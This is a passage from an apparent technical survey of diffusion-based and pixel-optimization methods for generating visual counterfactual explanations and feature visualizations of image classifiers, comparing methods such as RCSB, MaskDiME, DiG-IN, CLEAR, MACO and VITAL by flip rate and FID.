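The clean estimate matters most for the two large modern networks, whose decisions mostly don't change without it. It makes little difference for AlexNet. Väth and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's limited capacity forces it to learn only a few distinguishing features, which survive noise better.

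Cone projection considerably increased the oracles' agreement with the target class. Without it, ConvNeXt still classified 83% of the images as the target class, but the oracles rarely agreed, so most of the changes were adversarial. Some of the improvement comes from the robust helper, which can add features of the target class to an image even when the classifier under study contributes nothing. With the random network, the oracles still classified between 14% and 23% of the images as the target class, and nearly all of this effect disappeared without the helper.

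Väth and colleagues recommend discarding images that the classifier under study does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the random network's images but would not show how much the helper contributed to the remaining images.

They interpret the low agreement for ordinary classifiers as evidence that these networks rely on features of little real importance to the class. Another possibility is that the search finds patterns that the classifier is sensitive to but that rarely occur in photographs, and so play little part in its normal decisions.

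Results were worse when the target was not the closest class, as in changes from animals to food or landscapes. ConvNeXt's flip rate fell from 95% to 72%, and the share of its images that the Swin transformer classified as the target fell from 54% to 23%. There may be no small, realistic change between such different classes.

### Limiting where the image can change

Even a successful counterfactual may be hard to interpret if the whole image has changed. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul, another bird. The method altered the head, feathers, branch and copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had affected the classifier's decision.

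ACE tries to leave irrelevant areas alone by working in two stages. It first runs an adversarial attack on the pixels, with a diffusion model between the image and the classifier:

$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y'$ is the target class and $d$ is a distance. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the altered image $x'$ and then removes it, using 5 of 50 denoising steps for small face images. This removes most adversarial noise before the image reaches the classifier, so the attack has to make changes that survive denoising. ACE updates the image 50 times, backpropagating through the filter each time.

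The second stage marks the areas where the result differs most from the photograph. It then repeats the last denoising steps, replacing everything outside those areas with the original photograph, noised to the same level. On CelebA smiles, ACE with an $\ell_1$ penalty had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, at a similar flip rate. On ImageNet, its flip rate was only 47% for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), 77% for cougars and cheetahs, and 85% for two kinds of cat.

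*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* points out that the classifier does not guide the second stage, so the decision can change back. Its method, FastDiME, instead applies a mask during guided denoising, based on where the clean estimate differs from the photograph. It also computes the class gradient on the clean estimate without backpropagating through the denoising network. This makes it about 20 times as fast as comparable earlier methods, but on the three ImageNet pairs it flipped only 14% to 20% of decisions.

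### Redrawing a chosen region

RCSB, the method of Sobieski and colleagues, limits changes to regions chosen in advance. It finds these regions using Integrated Gradients, which estimates each pixel's importance by adding up the classifier's gradients along a path of images that ends at the photograph. The most important pixels tend to be scattered, so RCSB divides the image into small squares, adds up the importance within each and selects the highest-scoring squares until they cover, for example, 10% of the image.

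A diffusion model trained on pairs of incomplete and complete images then redraws this region. It fills in the missing part directly, without first turning the whole picture into noise, so at each step the classifier receives an image that is intact outside the region. Guidance uses the clean estimate, smooths the gradient over successive steps, and divides every gradient by the length of the first one. Unlike DVCE's normalization, this division lets guidance weaken as the classifier becomes more confident. RCSB needs no robust helper, and the classifier explained in its main experiments is an ordinary ResNet50.

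With a region covering 10% of the image, RCSB flipped 94.7% of decisions between zebras and sorrels, compared with 57.8% for DVCE. Its FID was 8.0, against 33.1 for DVCE. On COUT, a sparsity score from −1 to 1, RCSB scored 0.74 and DVCE −0.21. COUT is high if copying a few of the most changed pixels into the photograph switches the classifier's answer.

The FID advantage comes partly from the constraint, because most of the image is copied from a real photograph. In another experiment, Sobieski and colleagues replaced the selected regions with arbitrary brush-like shapes covering 10% to 20% of the image. FID improved further, to 6.7 for zebras and sorrels and from 23.0 to 12.4 for the two kinds of cat. They attribute this partly to the large areas that RCSB may have left unchanged.

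The same experiment shows a limit on what region-constrained counterfactuals can explain. RCSB flipped between 88% and 97% of decisions even when the regions had arbitrary shapes. In one photograph of a cat, adding tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout was enough to change the classifier's decision to "tiger". Because everything outside the region is fixed, the change inside it must have caused the new decision, an advantage over unconstrained methods. But a successful edit shows only that changing the region is sufficient, not that the original decision depended mainly on that region or that the visible part of the edit mattered more than faint patterns in the same edit.

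### Masks that follow the gradient

A fixed region can also be too rigid, because the relevant area can change during denoising. A smile, for example, may begin with the lips and later involve the cheeks. MaskDiME (Guo et al., February 2026) recalculates the region at every step from the classifier's gradient.

The method takes the absolute gradient at each pixel, averages it over the three colours and keeps the highest 5% of pixels for smiles or 10% for most other tasks. The noisy image can change only within this mask. Elsewhere, the method replaces it with the photograph at the same noise level. A smaller mask, usually the half of those pixels with the largest gradients, determines which changes enter the clean image that the classifier receives next. Guo and colleagues found that with a single mask, the class gradient faded as the image approached the target class, and the terms that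 preserve the photograph outweighed it.

MaskDiME uses the one-step clean estimate, which made it over 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME on 1,000 faces. It needed about a tenth of the memory of ACE or RCSB. An ablation on smiles separates the effects of stronger guidance and masking:

| Version | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Clean estimate, no mask | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| Guidance eight times as strong, no mask | 100% | 15.94 |
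| Strong guidance, fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| Strong guidance, changing masks | 100% | 0.71 |

Stronger guidance accounts for the higher flip rate. Masking then lowers the FID, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better edits from that of leaving more of the photograph untouched. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn that noisy gradients can misplace the masks on ImageNet.

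Oueslati and colleagues likewise limit changes with a gradient-based mask, but also let users switch individual concepts on or off. This makes it easier to test a specific suspicion about a decision, provided the model has learned the relevant concept.

### Refining the image at one noise level

In *FiRe* (August 2026), Zeng, Guo and colleagues keep the noise at one level instead of moving from high to low noise as usual. They argue that early, high-noise steps can change too much of the image, while late, low-noise steps may not be able to change enough. Their method therefore mixes the photograph with noise once, at 60% photograph and 40% noise, and keeps improving this noisy image at the same level.

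After each update, a separately trained network called Pixel Mean Flow predicts the clean image in a single run. This replaces DiME's repeated denoising and the lower-quality clean estimate of an ordinary diffusion model. FiRe keeps a record of every area that earlier updates were allowed to change, so that a later mask doesn't erase a half-finished edit. A second mask with soft edges controls which changes appear in the clean image.

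The strength of guidance depends on how far the search has progressed and how much the classifier still has to change. After the first update, it is

$$\eta_k = 0.02 \cdot \frac{k}{14} \cdot \frac{0.85 - p}{0.85},$$

where $k$ is the update number, counted from zero, and $p$ is the target class's probability. At $k = 7$ and a probability of 34%, this gives $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.006$. The search ends when the probability reaches 85%, or after 15 updates.

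FiRe made 1,000 counterfactual faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with an eighth of the arithmetic operations. But training the clean-image predictor for these faces took 20.4 hours on four processors. If a suitable diffusion model already existed, FiRe would have to produce nearly 100,000 images to make up for that training time, because it saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 images.

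On larger CelebA faces, before Zeng and colleagues added any masks, keeping the noise level fixed raised the flip rate from 90.3% to 95.2% and lowered the FID from 31.5 to 19.1. With 20% noise, the full method flipped only 87.3% of decisions. With 80% noise, it flipped 99.9%, but its FID was 12.6, compared with 1.98 at the default level. Stopping early improved the FID from 3.47 to 1.98 without affecting the flip rate, because the method no longer exaggerated changes that were already sufficient.

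The next table gives the results that Guo et al. and Zeng et al. report for smiles and for zebras and sorrels. ACE is the version with an $\ell_1$ penalty.

| Method | Smiles: FID | Smiles: sFID | Smiles: flip rate | Zebras and sorrels: FID | Zebras and sorrels: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 97.2% | 222.9 | 0% |
| DVCE | – | – | – | 33.1 | 57.8% |
| ACE | 1.27 | 3.97 | 97.6% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
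| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 99.0% | 96.5 | 14.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 4.79 | 99.8% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 3.29 | 100% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 3.14 | 100% | – | – |

FiRe's FID for smiles is less than a quarter of DiME's, but its sFID is about 64% of DiME's, so much of the apparent progress on faces disappears when the comparison excludes the original photographs. The improvement on ImageNet is more convincing because early methods often failed to change the classifier's decision. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe only on faces and chest X-rays, so its advantage may not carry over to problems with many classes.

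The comparisons for ACE, RCSB, MaskDiME and FiRe also lack the agreement rates that revealed many adversarial changes in DVCE's images. A flip rate of 100% shows that the search reliably changes the prediction of the classifier guiding it, but without a check by independent classifiers or people, it is unclear how often the visible edit caused the change.

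## Counterfactual images made in latent and text space

Most of the counterfactual methods described so far need a diffusion model trained on the same kind of picture as the classifier, such as faces or ImageNet photographs. To explain a classifier of car models, DVCE would need a diffusion model for cars and a robust classifier trained on the same car models. Stable Diffusion can draw cars, food, birds and faces, so it could replace the specialized diffusion models. It can also make larger changes to shape, because it can draw a new object instead of recolouring the old one.

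Stable Diffusion normally takes its subject from a text prompt. If the prompt contains the word "zebra", the image will probably have stripes whether or not the classifier responds to them. A counterfactual is supposed to show which changes matter to the classifier, and changes that come from the prompt alone don't show that.

### Replacing a word in the caption

DiG-IN's optimizer, which adjusts the starting noise and text encodings of Stable Diffusion, can also produce counterfactuals. Augustin and colleagues call them universal because the method needs no extra training and works for any classifier trained on natural images. They used the same settings for ImageNet, birds, dishes, cars and faces. Suppose the photograph shows a dog at the beach and the target class is "cat". The method works as follows:

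1. Describe the photograph. OpenFlamingo, a model that captions images, extends "an image of a dog" to "an image of a dog at the beach".
2. Find inputs that reproduce the photograph. Running DDIM backwards gives a starting latent, but denoising it often fails to restore the picture. Null-text inversion corrects this by optimizing a separate encoding of the empty prompt for each step.
3. Locate the object. While the model redraws the photograph, the program stores its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each position. The maps for "dog" give a rough outline, and a segmentation model turns five points from it into a precise mask.
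4. Replace "dog" with "cat" in the caption and generate again. For part of the process, the program inserts the stored attention maps, so that "cat" affects the positions that "dog" affected before. Without them, changing one word can change the whole scene.
5. Optimize the starting latent and all the text encodings for 20 updates, using the classifier.

The last step maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid \mathcal{D}(z)) - w_1 \lVert (1-S_z)\odot(z-\mathcal{E}(\hat x))\rVert^2 - w_2 \lVert (1-S_x)\odot(\mathcal{D}(z)-\hat x)\rVert^2,$$

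where $\hat x$ is the photograph, $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are the encoder and decoder, $z$ is the final latent, and $y$ is the target class. The masks $S_z$ and $S_x$ are 1 on the object and 0 on the background, with blurred edges. If a background pixel changes by 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the last term before weighting. The same change adds 0.01 at an edge where the mask is 0.8, and nothing on the object itself.

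DiG-IN can turn a church into a mosque or a custard apple into a strawberry because its objective does not favour the smallest change to the object. DVCE penalizes every changed pixel, and for targets such as "convertible" it sometimes added features of the class without forming a coherent object. But DiG-IN's objective also allows unnecessary changes, such as redrawing an animal's fur when only the ears affect the classifier's output.

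### The comparison with DVCE

Augustin and colleagues compared the two methods in a study with 30 unpaid participants and 30 randomly chosen image pairs. The classifier was a vision transformer, ViT-B. Each participant judged between 1 and 30 pairs, with the original photograph and four training images of the target class for reference.

| Judgement | DiG-IN | DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
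| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Changes mainly the class object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| Better counterfactual overall | 59.5% | 18.1% |

Participants rated the two methods equal in the remaining 22.5% of cases. The large differences suggest that DiG-IN's images are much easier to interpret. They don't show that DiG-IN changes the classifier's decision more reliably, because the researchers excluded pairs in which the classifier gave either image a target-class probability below 80%.

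The study also doesn't separate the optimizer's contribution from Stable Diffusion's. Images that Stable Diffusion generated from the new caption alone might also look realistic and show clear features of the target class, but the study did not include any.

### How much the class name contributes

Replacing the word in the caption changes the image toward the target class before the method uses the classifier. Augustin and colleagues say that the resulting images often get a low target probability and contain unnecessary changes. When they replaced "Walker hound" with "redbone", another breed of dog, the new caption produced an image with a target probability of 0.00, and optimization raised it to 0.99. When they changed a head of cabbage to a cauliflower, the probability rose from 0.02 to 0.99. The classifier's gradient clearly mattered in these cases, but the researchers chose them to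 show where the caption fails. They don't report how often changing the caption is enough by itself.

They also made counterfactuals of the same photographs for four classifiers, including the large EVA02-L, and found that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the image. The class name was the same each time, so it can't explain those differences, though it could still explain what the four images have in common.

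The problem is most obvious for faces. Augustin and colleagues edited a face from "smiling" to "looking sad". Their classifier was a version of CLIP that compared each image with one caption for each expression, and they gave Stable Diffusion the same captions. The edit kept the person recognizable, but the prompt had already specified the change the counterfactual was meant to reveal.

When a classifier gets a photograph wrong, the target is the correct class, which the caption already names, so the method doesn't need to replace a word. Augustin and colleagues did this for EVA02-L and still reached high target probabilities, although most of the errors turned out to come from ambiguous or wrong ImageNet labels.

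Counterfactuals were more informative for a CLIP classifier that mistook 14% of ImageNet's viaducts for steel arch bridges. The edits that corrected its answer suggest that it relied on the shape of the arch. This fits the finding that it also classified stone arch bridges as steel ones, probably because the class name includes "arch bridge".

The methods differ most clearly on counterfactuals for hidden units, which have no target class to name. DiG-IN makes these by raising or lowering a unit's activation, and it reverses the mask so that the object stays the same while the background can change. For a ResNet50 neuron that people had labelled as spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. These edits greatly changed the probability of "fiddler crab" while barely changing the crab itself.

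In another test, Augustin and colleagues started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and increased activation along a direction in feature space that contributes to the "great white shark" logit. The surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. Because no prompt mentioned a shark, this is better evidence of a spurious feature than a counterfactual that starts by inserting the class name into the prompt.

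Replacing a word in the caption can also change the image's layout too much for 20 updates to restore it. Changing a polar bear to a brown bear altered the layout, but optimization restored it. With "American black bear", optimization did not restore the layout, and the result was too different from the photograph. An inaccurate mask causes similar problems because the distance term then protects the wrong area.

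### Filtering the classifier's gradient

Latent diffusion counterfactual explanations (LDCE; Schrodi and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's gradient to guide the denoising of a compressed code. To remove adversarial noise, it compares this gradient with the diffusion model's implicit classifier, the difference between the model's predictions with and without the target condition. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes LDCE as filtering the gradient patch by patch according to how well the two agree.

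The filter needs no robust classifier, but it makes the diffusion model partly determine which parts of the gradient affect the image. If a classifier recognizes sharks by the water and the diffusion model doesn't associate that kind of water with "shark", the filter may remove the evidence of this bias. Cone projection had a similar weakness, with a robust classifier in place of the diffusion model.

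*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses only the gradient of the classifier under study. Its method, ECED, starts with a map of the areas that matter most for the original class. Areas that score above 0.5 become the foreground, and the rest must stay the same. Encoding and decoding would alter the background slightly, so ECED makes 500 updates to the background's code and the decoder's weights to reproduce the original background.

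ECED then searches for a new foreground code. In each round, it adds 5 of 50 steps' worth of noise, denoises the code, restores the background and decodes the image. It computes the classifier's gradient with respect to the original code and sets it to zero outside the foreground, which Luu and colleagues call pruning. When only a small area can change, changing the classification usually takes more rounds, and they expect the changes there to become large enough to see.

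They prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90° from the full one. If $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ the pruned one, then

$$\cos\angle(u,v) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}.$$

If the foreground contains a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°, so a small enough step still favours the target class. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search reaches the target, or that the changes are recognizable features rather than adversarial patterns concentrated in a smaller area.

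In a test on 100 images, a threshold of 0.5 changed every decision, while 0.7, which leaves a smaller foreground, changed 95%. ECED took about 150 seconds per image. Luu and colleagues tested it on ResNet50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network. On ResNet50, ECED flipped 98.5% of decisions between zebras and sorrels. DVCE flipped 83.0%, but they ran it on a different classifier, a Swin transformer, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Results like these depend heavily on the setup. Luu and colleagues report an FID of 124.9 for DVCE on this pair, whereas Sobieski and colleagues' comparison gave 33.1 with a ResNet50.

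Luu and colleagues avoid using a robust classifier as a helper because people might attribute its features to the classifier under study. The same objection applies to their prompt, which is "A photo of a zebra" when the target is a zebra. The prompt probably has less influence than in DiG-IN, since each round has only five denoising steps and passes on only the code changed by the gradient. But it still affects both the final image and the gradient, which passes back through the denoising steps. For faces, they also had to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, so they lost some of the advantage of a general model.

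### Prompts learned from the classifier's answers

A prompt can also use tokens learned from a classifier's predictions instead of existing words. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME, which learns such tokens without using the classifier's gradients. TIME can therefore explain a classifier when only its predictions are available.

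It first learns context tokens that describe what the training images have in common, such as being close-up portraits. It then groups the images by the classifier's prediction and learns tokens for each class. Both stages optimize only the tokens' vectors, so that Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in those images as accurately as possible. The final prompt has the form "A [context] image with a [class]".

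To edit a photograph, TIME uses EDICT, the exactly reversible sampler, to add noise under the prompt for the original class $i$. It then removes the noise under the prompt for the target class $j$, with this prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_j) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C_i).$$

If the two prompts give predictions of 0.30 and 0.20 for some value, a weight of $w=3$ gives 0.60. The formula exaggerates the differences between the classes without changing what they share. In a test on 1,000 faces, it changed 92.9% of decisions, compared with 75.9% for ordinary classifier-free guidance.

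The classifier was a DenseNet121, tested on CelebA-HQ, a collection of larger face images. TIME changed 97.1% of smile decisions with an FID of 10.98. DiME changed 97.0% with an FID of 18.1, and ACE changed 95.0% with an FID of 3.21. ACE's FID rises to 26.1 without the step that copies unchanged areas back from the photograph, so TIME's images are more competitive than ACE's original FID suggests.

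Age was harder for TIME, which changed 89.9% of decisions. A face-recognition network matched only 79.3% of the edited faces to the original person. On road scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or move forward, TIME changed 81.8% of decisions but altered most of the picture. Its FID was 51.5, compared with 1.02 for ACE.

TIME's tokens describe how the two groups of images defined by the classifier's predictions differ, including differences that the classifier ignores. This limits how much information they contain about the classifier itself. Suppose two smile classifiers each agree with the true labels on 98% of the training faces. They must then agree with each other on at least 96%, so TIME learns from nearly the same groups of images for both. Their tokens will be almost identical even if one classifier responds to the mouth and the other to the cheeks.

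TIME also runs the classifier on the resulting image. If the classifier's decision hasn't changed, TIME tries again with more noise or a higher weight. This check selects images that change the decision but doesn't isolate the feature that changed it.

### Editing embeddings and concepts

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, January 2026) replaces text with the internal representation of a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. In its method, DiDAE, CLIP turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a diffusion model trained for this purpose turns an edited embedding back into an image. The diffusion model's starting noise comes from inverting the photograph, which preserves details that the embedding leaves out.

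A dictionary divides the embedding into separate directions, which ideally correspond to single attributes such as hair colour. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from the main ways in which the embeddings vary. DiDAE approximates the classifier by a weighted sum $w^\top z$ of the embedding $z$, whose sign gives the decision. To reverse the decision along direction $v_k$, it adds

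$$\delta = -\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k.$$

For example, $w = (2, 1)$ and $z = (1, 1)$ give a score of 3. Reaching a score of −3 requires changing the first coordinate by −3, which gives $(-2, 1)$, or the second by −6, which gives $(1, -5)$. The second coordinate must change twice as much because it has half the weight.

DiDAE can thus produce a separate counterfactual for each attribute without any search. But the formula can reverse the score along any direction with a nonzero weight, even one that hardly affects the classifier. The required change may then be so large that the embedding is unlike any the diffusion model was trained on. A counterfactual with reversed hair colour is weak evidence that the classifier relies on hair colour unless the change is reasonably small.

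Bender and Morik tested a ResNet-18 and simple linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings. To exclude adversarial changes, they counted a flip only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate the classifier, also changed its prediction. The table gives the results for blond hair in CelebA. SCE, the method from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, can't be applied to the linear classifiers.

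| Method | Confirmed flips, ResNet-18 | Confirmed flips, linear classifier on CLIP | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0% | 10.5% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 11.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | 11.5% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0% | – | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 49.0% | 12.04 |

Bender and Morik write that SCE did slightly better than DiDAE, but on the ResNet-18, SCE produced more than twice as many confirmed flips. One possible reason is that DiDAE explains a linear approximation of the ResNet-18 in CLIP's embedding space. If the network responds to something that CLIP doesn't represent, DiDAE can't show it. DiDAE doesn't have to approximate a linear classifier that already uses CLIP embeddings, and it has a clear advantage there.

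The concept-based method of Oueslati and colleagues, called C-VCE and published in July 2026, puts the editable attributes inside the denoising network itself. At its narrowest layer, the network predicts the probability of each labelled concept, such as "smiling" or "young". The user sets a concept to 0 or 1, and the rest of the network predicts the noise accordingly. An external classifier provides a gradient, but only to determine which area may change. Outside this area, the method replaces the predicted noise with

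$$\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

which is exactly the noise that makes the one-step clean estimate equal the photograph $\hat x$.

Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE only on CelebA and don't name the external classifier. For smiles, C-VCE flipped 97.9% of decisions, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes. C-VCE changed pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version.

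A test with an unusual combination of attributes reveals more. When the task was to add a beard to women's faces, the latent version of DVCE changed 74.8% of the classifier's decisions and C-VCE changed only 1.3%. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, so C-VCE mostly left the picture unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the images stay plausible, but it is a serious limitation for interpretation because it hides that the classifier would have accepted a beard on a woman's face. The researchers also say that correlations in the training data drive the edits.

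### Latent guidance without a prompt

CLEAR, from October 2026, uses existing flow-matching generators for faces and ImageNet instead of a general text-to-image model, with no prompt or class label during editing. These generators predict a velocity $v$ that moves a noisy code towards a clean one. CLEAR starts with a mix of 60% photograph and 40% noise and takes 20 steps. At each step, it estimates the clean image and computes the direction $u$ in which the code should move to favour the target class.

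If $u$ points partly against $v$, CLEAR splits it into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it. It keeps the perpendicular part and reduces the opposing one by the fraction

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right).$$

For example, it removes 40% of the opposing part at a cosine of −0.2 and all of it at −0.5 or below. In the experiments, it kept between 83% and 89% of that part, which corresponds to cosines of roughly −0.06 to −0.08, so the two directions were usually almost perpendicular even when they conflicted.

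CLEAR also recalculates the editable area at each step from the classifier's response. At the end, it copies all pixels outside this area from the photograph, since the decoder would otherwise alter them slightly. On CelebA-HQ smiles with a DenseNet-121, the full method changed 99.6% of decisions with an FID of 2.18. Keeping all of the opposing part raised the FID to 4.47, while removing all of it lowered the share of changed decisions to 95.6%. Giving the classifier the whole estimated image, without restoring the photograph outside the editable area, raised the FID to 9.74.

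Zeng and colleagues report that CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. Their comparison for ResNet50 also includes RCSB, which redraws a chosen region of the pixels. Each cell gives FID and flip rate.

| Method | Zebras and sorrels | Cougars and cheetahs | Two kinds of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE with class labels | 84.2, 88.0% | 71.0, 100% | 102.7, 99.0% |
| LDCE with text | 82.4, 81.0% | 91.2, 98.0% | 121.7, 99.0% |
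| ECED | 63.1, 98.5% | 47.0, 100% | 44.3, 100% |
| CLEAR | 24.3, 99.9% | 21.6, 100% | 26.7, 100% |
| RCSB | 8.0, 94.7% | 17.2, 100% | 23.0, 100% |

CLEAR did much better than the earlier latent methods without naming the target class in a prompt, so a high flip rate doesn't require one. Part of its FID advantage comes from copying pixels, and RCSB still had the lowest FID on all three pairs. Only the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the target class, which makes the source of an edit easier to identify than in DiG-IN. But unlike Bender and Morik, Zeng and colleagues did not check the flips with a second network, so some may be adversarial.

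## Alternatives to guidance: constrained pixels and trained feature inversion

All the methods described so far use a diffusion model, which makes it hard to tell what the classifier contributed to an image. Researchers accept this problem mainly because plain pixel optimization fails on large classifiers. But two newer methods optimize pixels and work on vision transformers, so a generator may not be necessary. A third method uses a diffusion model, but trains it to turn a classifier's features back into images instead of guiding it towards a high activation.

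### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues designed magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) for large classifiers, on which the older Fourier method puts too much energy into fine detail. Each wave in an image's Fourier representation has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

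$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels and $\tau$ is a random alteration of the image. Suppose the average photograph contains a slow wave of strength 10 and a very fast one of strength 0.1. MACO can slide the fast wave sideways, but the wave never changes any pixel by more than 0.1, however much a stronger one would raise the activation. The search can still draw shapes, because people recognize objects mainly from phase.

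MACO needs no penalty weights and runs for only 256 steps. It randomly alters the image in two ways, by adding a little noise and by taking crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and makes the final image transparent where they were weak, so viewers see the areas that mattered most to the search.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on a ResNetV2 and two vision transformers, a ViT and FlexiViT, which accepts patches of different sizes. They also counted how often six other classifiers recognized the intended class. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest result among those six.

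| Classifier | FID, MACO | FID, Fourier | Recognized by others, MACO | Recognized by others, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 230.7 | 250.3 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 241.7 | 257.8 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 312.7 | 318.2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

MACO's images are much easier for other classifiers to recognize, but only slightly more realistic. An ablation on FlexiViT suggests that the magnitude constraint isn't enough by itself. Without the crops and noise, MACO's FID was 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its random alterations. Removing the crops and noise also more than doubled the logit, from 5.1 to 11.7, so the more natural images did not produce the highest logit.

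In the experiment with partly covered photographs, MACO helped people where the Fourier method had not. Compared with seeing no visualization, MACO images without transparency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. This would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to 79%, for example. Participants still found the ViT harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. Because the units were class outputs, such as "peacock" and "hot dog", participants could also do well just by recognizing the class.

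The constraint also rules out some natural patterns. A close-up of a zebra's coat concentrates its energy in a few spatial frequencies, whereas MACO has to spread it as in an average photograph. MACO therefore can't produce the ideal image for a unit that responds most to regular stripes filling the frame.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO only with methods that have no learned prior, because a generator would almost automatically get a better FID. Zhou and colleagues compared MACO with guided diffusion in the rating study on DINOv3 features, where guided diffusion scored higher. MACO is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses it to visualize the neurons that contribute to a prediction.

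### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also optimizes pixels, but it matches the distribution of the image's activations throughout the network to that of real photographs, rather than making the activation as large as possible. For a class, the reference set is 50 random training photographs of that class. For a hidden neuron, it is the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, each from a different photograph.

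The method compares one channel at a time. It sorts the channel's activations over all positions in each reference image and averages the sorted lists. It then sorts the generated image's activations and penalizes the squared difference at each rank. Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged reference list is 0, 0, 1, 5, with one strong response. If the generated image has activations of 4, 0, 5 and 3, their targets by rank are 1, 0, 5 and 0, so the loss is $(3^2 + 0 + 0 + 3^2)/4 = 4.5$. The gradient suppresses the two extra responses and leaves the strongest one unchanged. This removes the repeated patches of fur or pepper that ordinary maximization produces.

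However, sorting discards the positions, so the loss doesn't require an object's parts to be in the right places. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and problems with complex scenes such as an ambulance.

For hidden neurons, the method multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. Layer-wise relevance propagation estimates this relevance by tracing the neuron's activation back through the network to see how much each earlier activation contributed to it. Grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds, but if it contributes nothing to a beak neuron, its relevance is near zero and the generated image doesn't need to contain grass.

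VITAL was tested on five ImageNet classifiers, including a ConvNeXt and two large vision transformers. The table shows how often the classifier under study and a separate CLIP model each recognized the intended class in the generated images. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Own accuracy, VITAL | Own accuracy, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, photographs |
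|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 29% | 67% | 13% | 69% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 9% | 59% | 9% | 71% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.97% | 66% | 64% | 7% | 66% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% | 44% | 68% | 4% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% | 25% | 56% | 18% | 66% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images almost as often as photographs in three of the five cases. This is strong evidence that recognizable class images can be made for a large classifier without a generator. The size of VITAL's lead over MACO is less certain. In Fel and colleagues' tests, classifiers not used to make MACO's images still recognized 48% to 97% of them, whereas in the comparison with VITAL, even the target networks often failed to recognize them. The two sets of tests used different classifiers and settings, and MACO seems sensitive to settings. For ResNet50, raising the image resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels lowered MACO's accuracy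 from 29% to 2%.

For 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. VITAL's images activated the neuron more strongly than the photograph in 56% of comparisons. MACO's images did so in only 26%, although MACO is designed to maximize activation.

Görgün and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In one task of the first study, 58 participants named the subject of a class image without hints. Their answers were clearly closer in meaning to the true class for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that matches the averages and variances of features. In another task, they rated how well images of hidden neurons resembled the photographs that activate those neurons. VITAL also did better than MACO on this task, but the comparison favours VITAL because it is built to match such photographs.

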